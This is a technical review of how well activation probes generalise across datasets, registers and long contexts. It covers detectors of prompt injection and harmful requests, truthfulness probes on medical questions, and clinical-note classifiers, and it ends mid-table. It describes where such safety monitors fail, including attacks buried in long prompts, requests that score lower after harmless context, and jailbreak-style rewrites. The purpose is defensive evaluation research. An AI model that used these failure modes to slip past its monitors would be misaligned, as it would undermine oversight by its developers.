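Fomin's classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy on raw activations and 96.6% on features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the test to "Name That Dataset", a 2011 experiment in which Torralba and Efros used it to expose bias in image datasets. Later image datasets are much larger and supposedly more diverse, but in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) a neural network still identified an image's source more than 80% of the time for 16 of 20 combinations of datasets. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports 98.25% accuracy for six sources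 of text, although a person could also recognize two of them, computer code and Wikipedia.

A high score means a probe could use the source as a shortcut, but it may not be doing so. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) examined microscope slides of stomach tissue, from which a classifier could identify the hospital 91% of the time. Subtracting each hospital's average from its slides cut this to 71%. A stronger correction cut it below 60%, close to the 52% from always guessing the largest hospital, but did not further improve classification of the slides. The hospital information it removed was evidently not very relevant to that task.

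*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) tested reliance on the source more directly. The source of a tumour image could be predicted from the models' internal representations with 82% to 86% accuracy, compared with 71% for always guessing the most common source. But when the researchers hid the brain and left only the background, the models' accuracy in classifying the images fell to between 26% and 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. The models therefore relied mainly on the brain, even though their representations contained information about the source.

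As a quick first check, the hospital can train a classifier to predict from the activations which clinic each text came from. A low score would be reassuring, because a probe is unlikely to exploit a difference that a classifier trained to find it can't detect. If the classifier scores high, the hospital has reason to run the full leave-one-out test.

### Which features depend on one dataset

Fomin also tried to identify the individual features behind the losses. A linear probe trained on SAE features has one coefficient per feature, and the coefficient may shrink when a dataset leaves the training data. The retention score records the worst case:

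retention = the minimum, over all left-out datasets, of (coefficient without the dataset / coefficient with all datasets)

In an invented example, the hospital trains such a probe on notes from three sources and looks at two features:

| Feature responds to | All notes | Without crisis team | Without follow-up clinic | Without emergency department | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wish to die | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
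| A safety-planning heading | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The probe's coefficient on the heading falls by four-fifths when the crisis notes are held out of training, because the heading does little to predict the label in any other source.

Fomin limits the score to between 0 and 2 and marks a feature as dataset-dependent if its score is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) were below this cut-off on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

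Six of the 14 Llama features were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they looked like good evidence of an attack. But the coefficient of one of them fell to 3% of its original value when a single dataset was held out. Comparing how often the feature was active in each class would not have revealed this dependence on one dataset.

When Fomin deleted all 14 of these features, the average AUROC on the datasets with both labels went from 0.867 to 0.866, probably because other features carry much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the marked features cause the drop on unfamiliar datasets.

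Another reason for caution is that the features belong to the SAE probe, whose AUROC on left-out datasets was only 0.838, while the headline result of 0.912 comes from a probe on raw activations. Low retention also doesn't make a feature spurious. If one dataset supplies nearly all the attacks hidden in emails, a feature that detects such attacks will lose most of its coefficient without that dataset, even if the feature is genuine. At the hospital, a feature for suicide plans could get a low score just because only the crisis team asks about plans.

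### Seven fixes that did not work

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training sources, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table gives the change in accuracy on left-out datasets:

| Method | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Deleting the 22 dataset-dependent SAE features (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Training against a rival classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
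| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Giving small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Giving small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Deleting the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

The last result is the most informative. Deleting 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify datasets must also matter for detecting attacks. The average hides large differences between datasets, as accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

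Some overlap was almost inevitable with these datasets because 11 of the 17 have only one label. Anything that separates malicious from benign prompts therefore also helps identify the dataset, and a method that removes dataset information will also remove part of the concept. The hospital would have the same problem if all its crisis notes were labeled positive.

Fomin compares changes in accuracy with a gap in AUROC, which weakens the case against the seven methods. Accuracy here depends on a fixed threshold of 0.5, so a method could rank prompts better and still leave accuracy unchanged if the threshold was badly placed. The tuning was also limited, particularly for the rival classifier, whose effects varied from run to run. Still, the table gives no evidence that a hospital could fix a failing probe by reweighting its notes.

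### Pooling scores from different probes

Fomin calculated the 0.912 AUROC by pooling the scores from all the left-out datasets, even though each dataset's scores came from a separately trained probe. Pooling scores from different probes can make ranking look worse than it is.

Suppose the hospital holds out two clinics in turn. In the first, every positive note scores 0.9 and every negative note 0.6. In the second, the scores are 0.5 and 0.2. Each probe ranks its held-out clinic's notes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. When the scores are pooled, however, the second clinic's positive notes rank below the first clinic's negative notes. If all four groups of notes are the same size, a quarter of the positive-negative pairs are in the wrong order and the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

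The scores come from two probes that the hospital will never use together, and the final probe might not have the same difference in level. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) calls pooling "very risky" for this reason. If the final probe did have that difference, it could be a problem, because no single threshold would work for both clinics.

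David and colleagues repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test with 29 datasets and 168,440 texts, and report both measures for the seven datasets that contain both labels:

| Probe | Average of the seven AUROCs | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| Small neural network, all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 |

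The attention probe ranks texts best within a dataset, but a developer using the pooled figures would choose the average of the last 16 tokens. The more flexible probes seem to vary much more between training runs in the level of their scores.

Pooling can also lower the AUROC systematically. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) point out in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that leaving out a positive example makes the remaining training data slightly more negative. Many classifiers' predictions move towards the average training label, so each left-out positive example tends to get a lower score than it should. On random data, where a fair test gives an AUROC of 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23 when they left out one example at a time. The effect shrinks as the left-out groups get larger and their labels more mixed, but a dataset with only one label is large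 without being mixed.

In Fomin's collection, malicious prompts make up about 41% of the training data when the main password-extraction dataset is held out and about 52% when Dolly is. Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which should cancel most of the effect of this change in balance. The hospital should do the same, or follow Austin and colleagues and drop training examples whose label is the opposite of the held-out dataset's until the balance is the same every time.

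Fomin's probes had trouble with ranking. Within single held-out datasets that contain both labels, where pooling can't affect the result, AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. The best threshold also varied, from 0.01 to 0.73, although one of the lowest values came from a dataset that is 95% malicious, where flagging nearly everything is a good strategy. The 8.4-point gap includes both ranking and threshold errors, which can't be separated cleanly using the published figures.

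### A shared pool of benign texts

Computing the AUROC separately for each dataset and then averaging avoids pooling, but it leaves out every dataset with only one label. HarmBench is one of these, so its 42.8% could again be due to either poor ranking or a misplaced threshold.

Nine of the datasets in *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) contain malicious text, but only four of those have benign text of their own. David and Fomin therefore compare the malicious texts in each dataset with a shared pool of benign texts. Their shared-benign AUROC is the chance that a random malicious text from the dataset scores above a random text from the pool, and it can be calculated for all nine.

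On Llama-3.1-8B, with no classification instruction added to the prompt, a similar probe scored 0.809 on HarmBench and 0.983 on AdvBench. It ranked HarmBench requests above benign texts about four times in five, which suggests that a misplaced threshold explains a good part of the 42.8%. It doesn't explain all of it, because at a threshold that flagged 1% of the benign texts, the probe caught only 24% of the HarmBench requests.

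A shared pool alone does not make scores from different probes comparable. David and Fomin warn that differences in level between training runs still affect their absolute figures, so they rely on comparisons between methods. The hospital can do better by keeping a pool of negative notes out of all training and rescoring the whole pool with each probe, so that every comparison is between two scores from the same probe.

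The pool should include denials and other difficult negatives from several clinics. If it contained only routine follow-up notes, a probe that recognised the crisis form would look excellent on notes from the crisis team. When a left-out clinic has enough positive and negative notes, the AUROC within that clinic still measures ranking better, because all the notes share the clinic's style.

### When the left-out datasets are a poor guide

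Fomin warns that the test is too easy when the datasets resemble one another, and one of the study's experiments illustrates this. Probes caught 71.1% of harmful requests when AdvBench and HarmBench were left out separately, but 44.6% when both were left out together. Training on at least one of the two datasets must therefore have helped probes catch harmful requests in the other.

A held-out hospital can also be very similar to the one used for training. In *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, a language model trained on notes from one campus did about equally well at other hospitals in the same health system. This result is useful to that health system but is weak evidence that the model would work elsewhere. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* points out more generally that leaving out each centre in turn cannot guarantee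 good results in a kind of setting that none of the centres represents.

The test can also underestimate how well the final probe will work. A left-out dataset may differ more from the training data than any text the probe will be used on, and each test probe has less training data than the final one. If the hospital leaves out the crisis team, it loses most of its positive notes, so a bad result might reflect the shortage of examples as much as the change of source. Retraining on all the clinics with equally few positive notes would help separate the two explanations.

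The hospital could gather ten public datasets of forum posts, chatbot conversations and textbook cases about suicide, hold out each in turn, and get a good result every time. If none of the ten contained clinical shorthand, the hospital would still not know how its probe handles "SI x 2 wks, no plan".

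## Testing on medical text one change at a time

When a probe fails on a left-out clinic, the cause could be the clinic's shorthand, its mix of patients or how its staff selected the notes. A leave-one-dataset-out test changes all of these at once, so the fictional hospital would have to change them separately to learn what to fix. The main attempt to do this with medical text grew out of an older dispute about whether language models represent truth consistently.

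### The dispute over a truth direction

A truth direction is a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones on any topic. A probe that found one should work on many kinds of text. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that existing probes had not found one. They rebuilt a lie detector by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which used small neural networks rather than linear probes, and trained it on statements about topics such as animals and cities. It classified statements about science, a topic left out of training, with 81% to 83% accuracy. On negated versions of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science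 statements to only 53% to 60%.

Later that year, Marks and Tegmark got much better results with simpler sentences. Probes trained on city statements and their negations classified negated statements about Spanish words with 96% and 99% accuracy in two Llama-2 models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the wording scores 50% on the same test, so vocabulary can't explain the probes' accuracy. Marks and Tegmark could also make a model treat false statements as true by changing its activations.

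Both sides could be right, because a probe can miss a direction that exists. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain statements ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10 but well in the middle layers. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) handled negation by using two directions instead of one, and classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC of only 0.28 on basic true and false statements, but a probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each.

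Much of the evidence on both sides comes from training probes on one dataset and testing them on another, which can change the style, topic and how people made the questions and wrong answers. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on a dataset of common misconceptions had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on a second dataset, in which each item also included a passage of text. A probe trained on the second dataset reached 0.99. The first probes had evidently learned the wrong direction for the second dataset, but the comparison can't show which difference between the datasets caused this.

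### Three changes to medical exam questions

Mishra and colleagues tried to separate the effects of register, medical specialty and corpus. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a dataset in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's own words, clinical shorthand and internet slang. For example, a textbook question about the most common cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in shorthand.

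The researchers showed each question and answer to a language model and asked whether the answer was medically correct. A linear probe used the activation at the last token of the question to predict whether the answer was correct. Medical correctness is harder to probe for than the hospital's concept, because the probe can succeed only if the model knows some medicine, whereas a note that records suicidal thoughts states them outright. The researchers trained the probe on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on the other 100 in all four registers.

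Across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the probe's mean AUROC on textbook prose was 0.775, so it could fall by only 0.275 before reaching the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the table below, MMLU-medical is the medical part of a general knowledge benchmark, and MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams.

| Change | Drop in mean AUROC | Share of the margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|
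| Seven specialties to eight others | 0.031 | 11% |
| Textbook prose to the other registers | 0.095 | 35% |
| MedQA to MMLU-medical | 0.12 | 44% |
| MedQA to MedMCQA | 0.21 | 76% |

**Specialty.** Using 351 questions labelled by specialty, the researchers trained probes on seven of the 15 specialties and tested them on the other eight, repeating this with five random splits. Scores dropped only slightly, but they varied between specialties, from 0.71 for rheumatology to 0.86 for nephrology. A hospital repeating the test would soon run short of notes. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) used a probe to predict death from patients' notes and pooled all types of cancer because probes for single types were unstable in small groups.

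**Register.** The drop in AUROC averaged 0.095 but varied widely by register. Mean AUROC was 0.728 on patients' wording, 0.696 on slang and 0.631 on clinical shorthand, which was the hardest register for every model. (These scores imply an average drop of 0.090. The published 0.095 seems to use slightly higher textbook scores for two models.) The hospital's notes are mostly shorthand, so the relevant drop is the 0.144 on shorthand, which is larger than the drop on MMLU-medical. Claude's wording habits don't seem to explain the general result, because rewrites of 100 questions by Google's Gemini 3 Flash also gave an average drop of 0.079.

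Shorthand may give these models less to work with, so a lower score on it doesn't have to mean that the probe failed to transfer. When Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on shorthand, it reached only 0.684 on new shorthand, so nearly two-thirds of the drop remained even though the register didn't change. If the shorthand itself limits the score, no choice of training register would bring it back to 0.775.

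**Mixed-register training.** The researchers also trained a probe on the same 400 questions, divided equally among the four registers. With the layer held fixed, this raised the AUROC on the three non-textbook registers by an average of 0.061 and lowered it on textbook prose by at most 0.033. The gain on shorthand was above 0.12 for two of the models. But when the researchers picked the best layer for each register, the average gain was only about 0.033, and a probe trained on patients' wording alone did as well across the four registers as the mixed one (0.728 against 0.729). Mixing registers takes little extra work and is worth trying, but some of its benefit here may have come from compensating for a poor layer.

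**Corpus.** The probe did far worse on MedMCQA than on MMLU-medical, although both use four-option questions. Format was one possible cause, since MedQA questions describe a patient at length and many MedMCQA questions are a single line. Claude rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions as patient descriptions without changing the answers, which raised the average question length from 14 words to 58. The probe's AUROC was 0.559 on the rewritten questions and 0.561 on the originals. The estimate is rough with only 100 questions, but format is not the main cause.

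### Real patients, negations and the model's own answer

A language model's rewrites don't fully match how people write, so Mishra and colleagues also tested the probe on 84 questions that members of the public posted on Reddit. Claude extracted a correct claim from a clinician's reply to each question, then made a small edit to produce a false version. The AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, close to the scores on Claude's imitations of patients. The two smaller models scored 0.606 and 0.542, and 0.542 is not clearly better than guessing. The results for the larger models are encouraging, but only the questions were in people's own words, and the researchers picked the best layer for each model using the same 84 questions.

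Negation was still a problem. One question described a patient with schizophrenia who was producing breast milk. The correct answer was that the drug bromocriptine was not likely to be responsible, but the Llama probe gave this answer a score of 0.000. Of 32 highly confident errors that the researchers sorted by hand, seven were correct negative statements that the probe had rejected. This is another reason for the hospital to measure the error rate on denials separately.

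On the two larger models, the probe also had little or no advantage over asking the model whether an answer was correct. The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" in response to that question. Averaged over the registers, this measure came within 0.01 of the probe's AUROC for Qwen and Llama, and it fell less when the register changed (0.063, compared with 0.095 for the probe). On the smaller models, the probe's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.05 higher.

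The probe needs no generated answer, which Mishra and colleagues see as a remaining advantage, but this saves very little computation because the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are available at the end of the same pass through the model, before it generates anything. The hospital should add the model's direct answer to its baselines. The probe's raw scores were also badly calibrated.

### Is the corpus really what matters most?

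Mishra and colleagues conclude that the truth direction is largely robust to changes of register and specialty but fails under some changes of corpus. They attribute the large drop on MedMCQA to how its writers made the items, most plausibly how they wrote the wrong answers. Their comparison was uneven because they did not choose the layer in the same way for every change.

For each register, they reported the layer that did best on that register's test questions. For each new corpus, they kept the layer that had done best on MedQA's textbook questions. The first rule flatters the probe because it uses the test labels. The researchers did try other rules for the registers, which allows a fairer comparison:

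| Change | Drop with the best layer for each test set | Drop with one layer chosen on textbook prose |
|---|---|---|
| Other registers | 0.095 | 0.160 |
| MMLU-medical | about 0.10 | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA | unclear | 0.21 |

Changing the register hurt the probe more than moving to MMLU-medical when a single layer was used throughout, but the two changes hurt it about equally when the best layer was chosen for each test. Only MedMCQA stands out. The single-layer column is more realistic, since a hospital has to choose a layer before it has labelled notes in a new style.

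One entry is unclear because Mishra and colleagues report a lower AUROC on MedMCQA with the best layer (0.503) than with the fixed layer (0.561). This can't be right if the fixed layer was among the candidates, because the best layer would then score at least 0.561.

The choice of probe may matter as much as the choice of corpus. A difference-of-means probe, at the layer chosen on textbook prose, lost 0.075 when the register changed. Mishra and colleagues treat this as similar to the 0.095 loss for logistic regression, but the fairer comparison is probably with logistic regression's loss of 0.160. By that comparison, the simpler probe lost about half as much. Its advantage was clearest on shorthand, where it beat logistic regression in all four models.

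**Answer length as a clue.** When Claude rewrote the answers, it tended to make correct ones longer than wrong ones. A classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten questions and answers, but 0.52 on the original MedMCQA ones. A probe trained and tested on MedQA's original answers, where word count is also nearly useless, still reached 0.653, so it was detecting more than length.

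But 0.653 is far below 0.775 and almost exactly the main probe's score on MMLU-medical (0.652). Much of the apparent drop on MMLU-medical could therefore come from losing clues that Claude had added rather than from the change of exam. Mishra and colleagues say length doesn't affect their comparisons because they built the inputs for every condition in the same way. However, the MedMCQA items in the main test kept their original answers, and the MMLU-medical items seem to have kept theirs too.

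Another of their results fits this explanation. Rewriting the questions alone had made no difference, but when Claude rewrote both the questions and the answers for 100 MedMCQA items, the main probe's AUROC rose to 0.727. Something about the answers therefore caused most of the gap, but it could be Claude's style or the length of the answers as easily as the skill of whoever wrote the wrong options.

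The researchers concluded that item construction caused the 0.21 drop because register and topic could not account for all of it. The largest drops they had measured for those two add up to 0.149. With the register drop from the single-layer rule, however, the sum is 0.160 + 0.031 = 0.191, which leaves only about 0.02 for item construction to explain. The researchers acknowledge that adding drops like this is crude, because the effects may not be independent.

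The models may also have learned less of the material that MedMCQA covers. Training and testing a probe on MedMCQA's original items would help check this, but the study reports that result only for items that Claude had rewritten. In the reverse direction, a probe trained on original MedMCQA items reached 0.670 on MMLU-medical, as good as the probe trained on MedQA (0.669 under the same layer rule). If the probe had learned a direction peculiar to MedMCQA, it should have done worse. This suggests that the two probes learned something in common and that MedMCQA is a hard test for models of this size.

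The small effect of specialty and the near-failure on MedMCQA hold up despite these objections, but the claim that corpus matters more than register does not. It would be a mistake for a hospital to use this study to justify training a probe on textbook prose and then using it on shorthand.

The hospital could run the same kind of test with tighter controls. It would choose one layer using the crisis team's notes and use it for every test. It would test the probe on the same notes written out in full sentences, on the crisis team's notes about patients with other diagnoses, and on notes from another clinic. For each change, it would train a second probe on the new text to check whether the new notes are simply harder to classify.

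### Discharge summaries from a real hospital

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) used real clinical text instead of exam questions rewritten in shorthand. Its 8,617 discharge summaries came from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. A medical coder had given each summary a main diagnosis code, and the researchers grouped the codes into 17 categories, such as circulatory disease. They looked for SAE features that distinguished each category from the rest in 11 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

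The best single feature for a category had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A linear probe on the full activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 in 10 of the 11 models. The activations therefore contain information about the category when the models read real notes, and one feature captures a good part of it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then asked whether the features respond to a patient's clinical situation or to something cheaper, such as the names of diseases. They took the ten best features for each category and counted how many became active on different kinds of text. These are averages for the five Qwen models:

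| Text | Active features out of ten |
|---|---|
| Discharge summary from the same category | 10 |
| Diagnosis alone, such as "acute myocardial infarction" | 2.0–2.7 |
| Title of the category | 1.3–2.9 |
| Discharge summary from the neighbouring category | 0.3–0.6 |
| Short sentences about geography, sports and food | 0–0.016 |

The researchers conclude that the features respond to the clinical narrative as a whole rather than to isolated terms, but text length could explain part of the pattern. They define a feature as active when it is among the strongest features at a token, so a longer text gives each feature more chances to be active. A feature that was active at random on one token in 500 would appear at least once in about 98% of 2,000-token summaries but in only 1% of five-token diagnoses. The low counts for bare diagnoses, titles and non-clinical sentences are therefore weak evidence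 for the researchers' conclusion. A better test would compare passages of equal length, or put the diagnosis inside a long and otherwise uninformative note.

Length can't explain the result for neighbouring categories, because those summaries are full length. This result is the best evidence in the table that the features are specific to a category. It also suggests that vocabulary matters, since a diagnosis of a few words activated several times as many features as a whole summary from a neighbouring category. The summaries still contained their "Discharge Diagnosis" section, which often states the answer. Deleting that section and repeating the analysis would show how much the features depend on it.

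The figure of ten for full summaries is also doubtful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say all ten features are active by construction because they selected the features on such notes. But they selected for a high AUROC, which doesn't guarantee that a feature is active in every note. A feature that was active in every summary from its own category and in only 3% to 6% of those from the neighbouring one would separate the two with an AUROC of at least 0.94. The best features scored 0.80 to 0.92 against all other categories together. Unless the features respond more to distant categories than to neighbouring ones, the true count for full summaries must be below ten.

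The published list of categories also mislabels many of its codes. In ICD-9, the coding system the study used, codes 390 to 459 are circulatory diseases, but the list calls them diseases of the sense organs. Every later name is shifted in the same way, so 11 of the 17 categories have the wrong name. This doesn't affect the results if it is only a printing error, but if the researchers used the list in their experiments, the category titles they tested were often matched to the wrong group of patients.

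The study also includes a test on text of a very different kind. Without refitting anything, the researchers applied the directions they had found in discharge summaries to questions from patients. In the Qwen models the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.82. They express this as the share of the margin over guessing that survived:

retention = (AUROC on patient questions − 0.5) / (AUROC on discharge summaries − 0.5)

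Retention ranged from 45% to 86%. It is useful for comparing models that start from different levels, but it can make a weak model look better than it is. A model fine-tuned on medical text retained 76%, but its AUROC was only 0.691 to begin with and fell to 0.646. The test also changed the register, length and source of the text together, so we can't tell which of them caused the loss.

### Unsupported statements and drug reactions

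A probe might also check a summary for statements that the patient's record doesn't support. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) used 100 discharge summaries written by doctors and 100 written by a language model. Two medical experts had marked the words in each summary that the account of the patient's hospital stay did not support. The researchers ran every summary through a language model twice, with and without that account. A classifier then scored each token using the differences between the two runs and other measurements.

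The method is only partly an activation probe, because its features include the model's attention and output probabilities as well as summary measures of its activations. The most consistently useful feature in the best classifiers measured how much the account of the hospital stay changed the model's output. Logistic regression on the same features did worse than the more flexible classifiers.

Xiao and colleagues mainly report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing would score about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries, where 7.3% of tokens were unsupported, and about 0.02 on the model-written ones, where 2.05% were. The best classifier for each of six models scored 0.36 to 0.60 on the doctors' summaries and 0.19 to 0.31 on the model-written ones. The best of eight existing methods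 scored at most 0.13 on the doctors' summaries. The classifiers' advantage was smaller on the model-written summaries, and for one 70-billion-parameter model the scores were nearly equal (0.194 against 0.183).

Errors are less common in the model-written summaries, and that alone would lower the scores, so the lower scores don't mean those errors are harder to find. For the two medical models with detailed results, the highest AUROCs were 0.89 and 0.88 on the doctors' summaries and 0.88 and 0.94 on the model-written ones.

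Both sets rely on accounts of hospital stays from the same Boston database, so training a classifier on the doctors' summaries and testing it on the model-written ones would test the effect of changing little besides the author. Hospitals that adopt AI drafting will make the same change. Xiao and colleagues instead trained and tested within each set. The sets are also small, with about 290 unsupported passages in the doctors' summaries and 110 in the model-written ones. An unsupported statement may still be true, since a doctor can know things that the account of the stay leaves out.

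In *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025) gave a model only the names of drugs, rather than clinical text. They trained a linear classifier on the resulting SAE features to predict whether each drug can cause a particular harm, using 399 drug-harm pairs from an established reference list. The AUROC was 0.96 for acute kidney injury, 0.90 for acute liver injury, 0.95 for heart attack and 0.96 for gastrointestinal bleeding.

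These scores suggest that the model has learned a good deal of pharmacology. They don't show that a probe could find a reaction in a patient's note, where the drug may be harmless to that patient or a rash may have another cause. The cross-validation was also fairly easy, because drugs of the same class often share side effects and parts of their names, and random splits can put them in both the training and test sets. Leaving out whole classes of drugs would be a harder test. Some of the features the classifier used look accidental, including one for footwear and ankles that helped to predict kidney injury. Berkowitz and colleagues judged that fewer than half of the features were related to science.

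### Records that nobody here has tested

All the discharge summaries in these studies came from the same Boston database, and all the exam questions were in English. Xiao and colleagues note that they did not test radiology reports or progress notes. None of the studies in this section tested a probe on nursing notes, emergency triage notes, crisis forms or notes drafted by AI scribes, and none tried to detect suicidal thoughts. Mishra and colleagues used shorthand that a language model wrote from exam questions, which is the closest match in style to "SI x 2 wks, no plan".

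## Reading long records and conversations

A probe that detects "SI x 2 wks, no plan" in a short crisis note can still miss the same words deep in a long record. The fictional hospital trained its probe on single notes. If it now wants to scan a whole admission, or months of messages between a patient and a clinic, the probe will have to detect a familiar sentence among thousands of other tokens.

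The extra tokens in a long record or conversation change how the probe produces a single score, as well as the activations themselves, which depend on the surrounding text. McKenzie and colleagues found that a request for instructions on harassing people could score lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

### Four ways to combine token scores

A linear probe gives token j the score sⱼ = w·xⱼ + b, and a text of n tokens has n such scores. Mean pooling averages them, so every token counts equally:

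score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a running score in which older tokens gradually fade. The probe then takes the highest value that the running score reaches:

eⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·eⱼ₋₁, starting from e₀ = 0

score = max(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

With α at 0.5, the value that Kramár and colleagues used, each new token supplies half of the running score.

Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with one learned vector, q, for the weights and another, v, for the scores:

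score = Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)(v·xⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)

A hard maximum keeps only the highest-scoring token. MultiMax, a design by Kramár and colleagues, does this separately for H scoring vectors and adds up the results:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·xⱼ)

In their attention and MultiMax probes, each activation first passes through a small neural network, so these probes are not linear.

### Missed sentences and false alarms

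Suppose five neighbouring tokens record suicidal thoughts and score 4 each, every other token scores −1, and the hospital flags any text that scores above 0. In a 20-token note, the mean is (5×4 − 15)/20 = 0.25, and the probe flags the note. In a 10,000-token record, the mean is

(5×4 − 9,995)/10,000 = −0.9975

and the probe misses it. Lowering the threshold would hardly help. A record without the five tokens would average −1, only 0.0025 lower, and ordinary differences between records would easily swamp a gap that small.

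The other methods give different answers. The table assumes that the attention probe gives a hundred times as much weight to a token scoring 4 as to any other token. It also includes a compromise method, which uses the highest average score across any ten consecutive tokens.

| Pooling | Short note, five relevant tokens | Long record, five relevant tokens | Long record, one stray token scoring 4 |
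|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | −0.9975 | −0.9995 |
| Attention | 3.85 | −0.76 | −0.95 |
| Highest ten-token average | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| EMA, then maximum | 3.84 | 3.84 | 1.5 |
| Hard maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Attention pooling works very well on the short note and fails on the long record. The relevant tokens would need about 500 times the weight of the others to bring the long record's score up to 0, and training on short notes does not require the probe to learn a ratio that large.

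The hard maximum finds the sentence at any length, but it also flags a record because of one stray token. If each irrelevant token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance that at least one does so in a 10,000-token record is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

For a 20-token note the chance is 0.02%, so a test on short notes would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

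Tokens in real text are not independent, because their representations carry context from other sentences (*Pooling and Semantic Shift*, 2026). In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) prove that in a simplified model of attention, each layer widens the gaps between tokens' concept scores, so one token's score depends on the others. A misleading phrase is therefore likely to raise the scores of several neighbouring tokens together. If stray high scores were as common overall but always came in runs of ten, there would be one run for every ten stray scores, and the probe would falsely flag about 1% of records. The context of a long record could also make high scores more common. The hospital has to measure the false positive rate on whole records, because it can't calculate it from a rate per token.

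Averaging probe scores over a short window makes one token with a spuriously high score less likely to flag a whole exchange. For this reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, averaged scores over 16 tokens when training Anthropic's probes to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In use, they switched to an exponential moving average (EMA), which requires storing only one number.

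The best method also depends on how much of the text the concept occupies. On three text datasets, Goldberg and colleagues reached F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.70 by looking only for very high-scoring tokens, compared with 0.28 to 0.52 for mean pooling. Including more than the top 5% to 10% of the concept's token scores made detection worse. For high-stakes interactions, however, McKenzie and colleagues found that mean and attention pooling usually beat the maximum. They suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

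A note usually mentions suicidal thoughts in only a few words, which favours using the maximum probe score or a short window. But whether those words make the note positive can depend on a date or the word "denies" some distance away. A short window will then work only if the language model has already carried that information into the window's activations.

### The Gemini study

The most thorough test of these methods on long text is the study of cyberattack probes by Kramár and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the main probes on 3,175 examples, of which 41 were multi-turn conversations and the rest short prompts. They chose thresholds using separate short attacks and ordinary short requests unrelated to coding.

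The test data were deliberately different and included coding requests, harmless questions about cybersecurity, multi-turn conversations, known methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and attacks rewritten as stories. For the long prompts, the team surrounded a short request with code repositories until the prompt approached Gemini's context limit. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team placed attacks at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

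They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The table gives the main results, along with those for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the team asked it to classify the prompts itself:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
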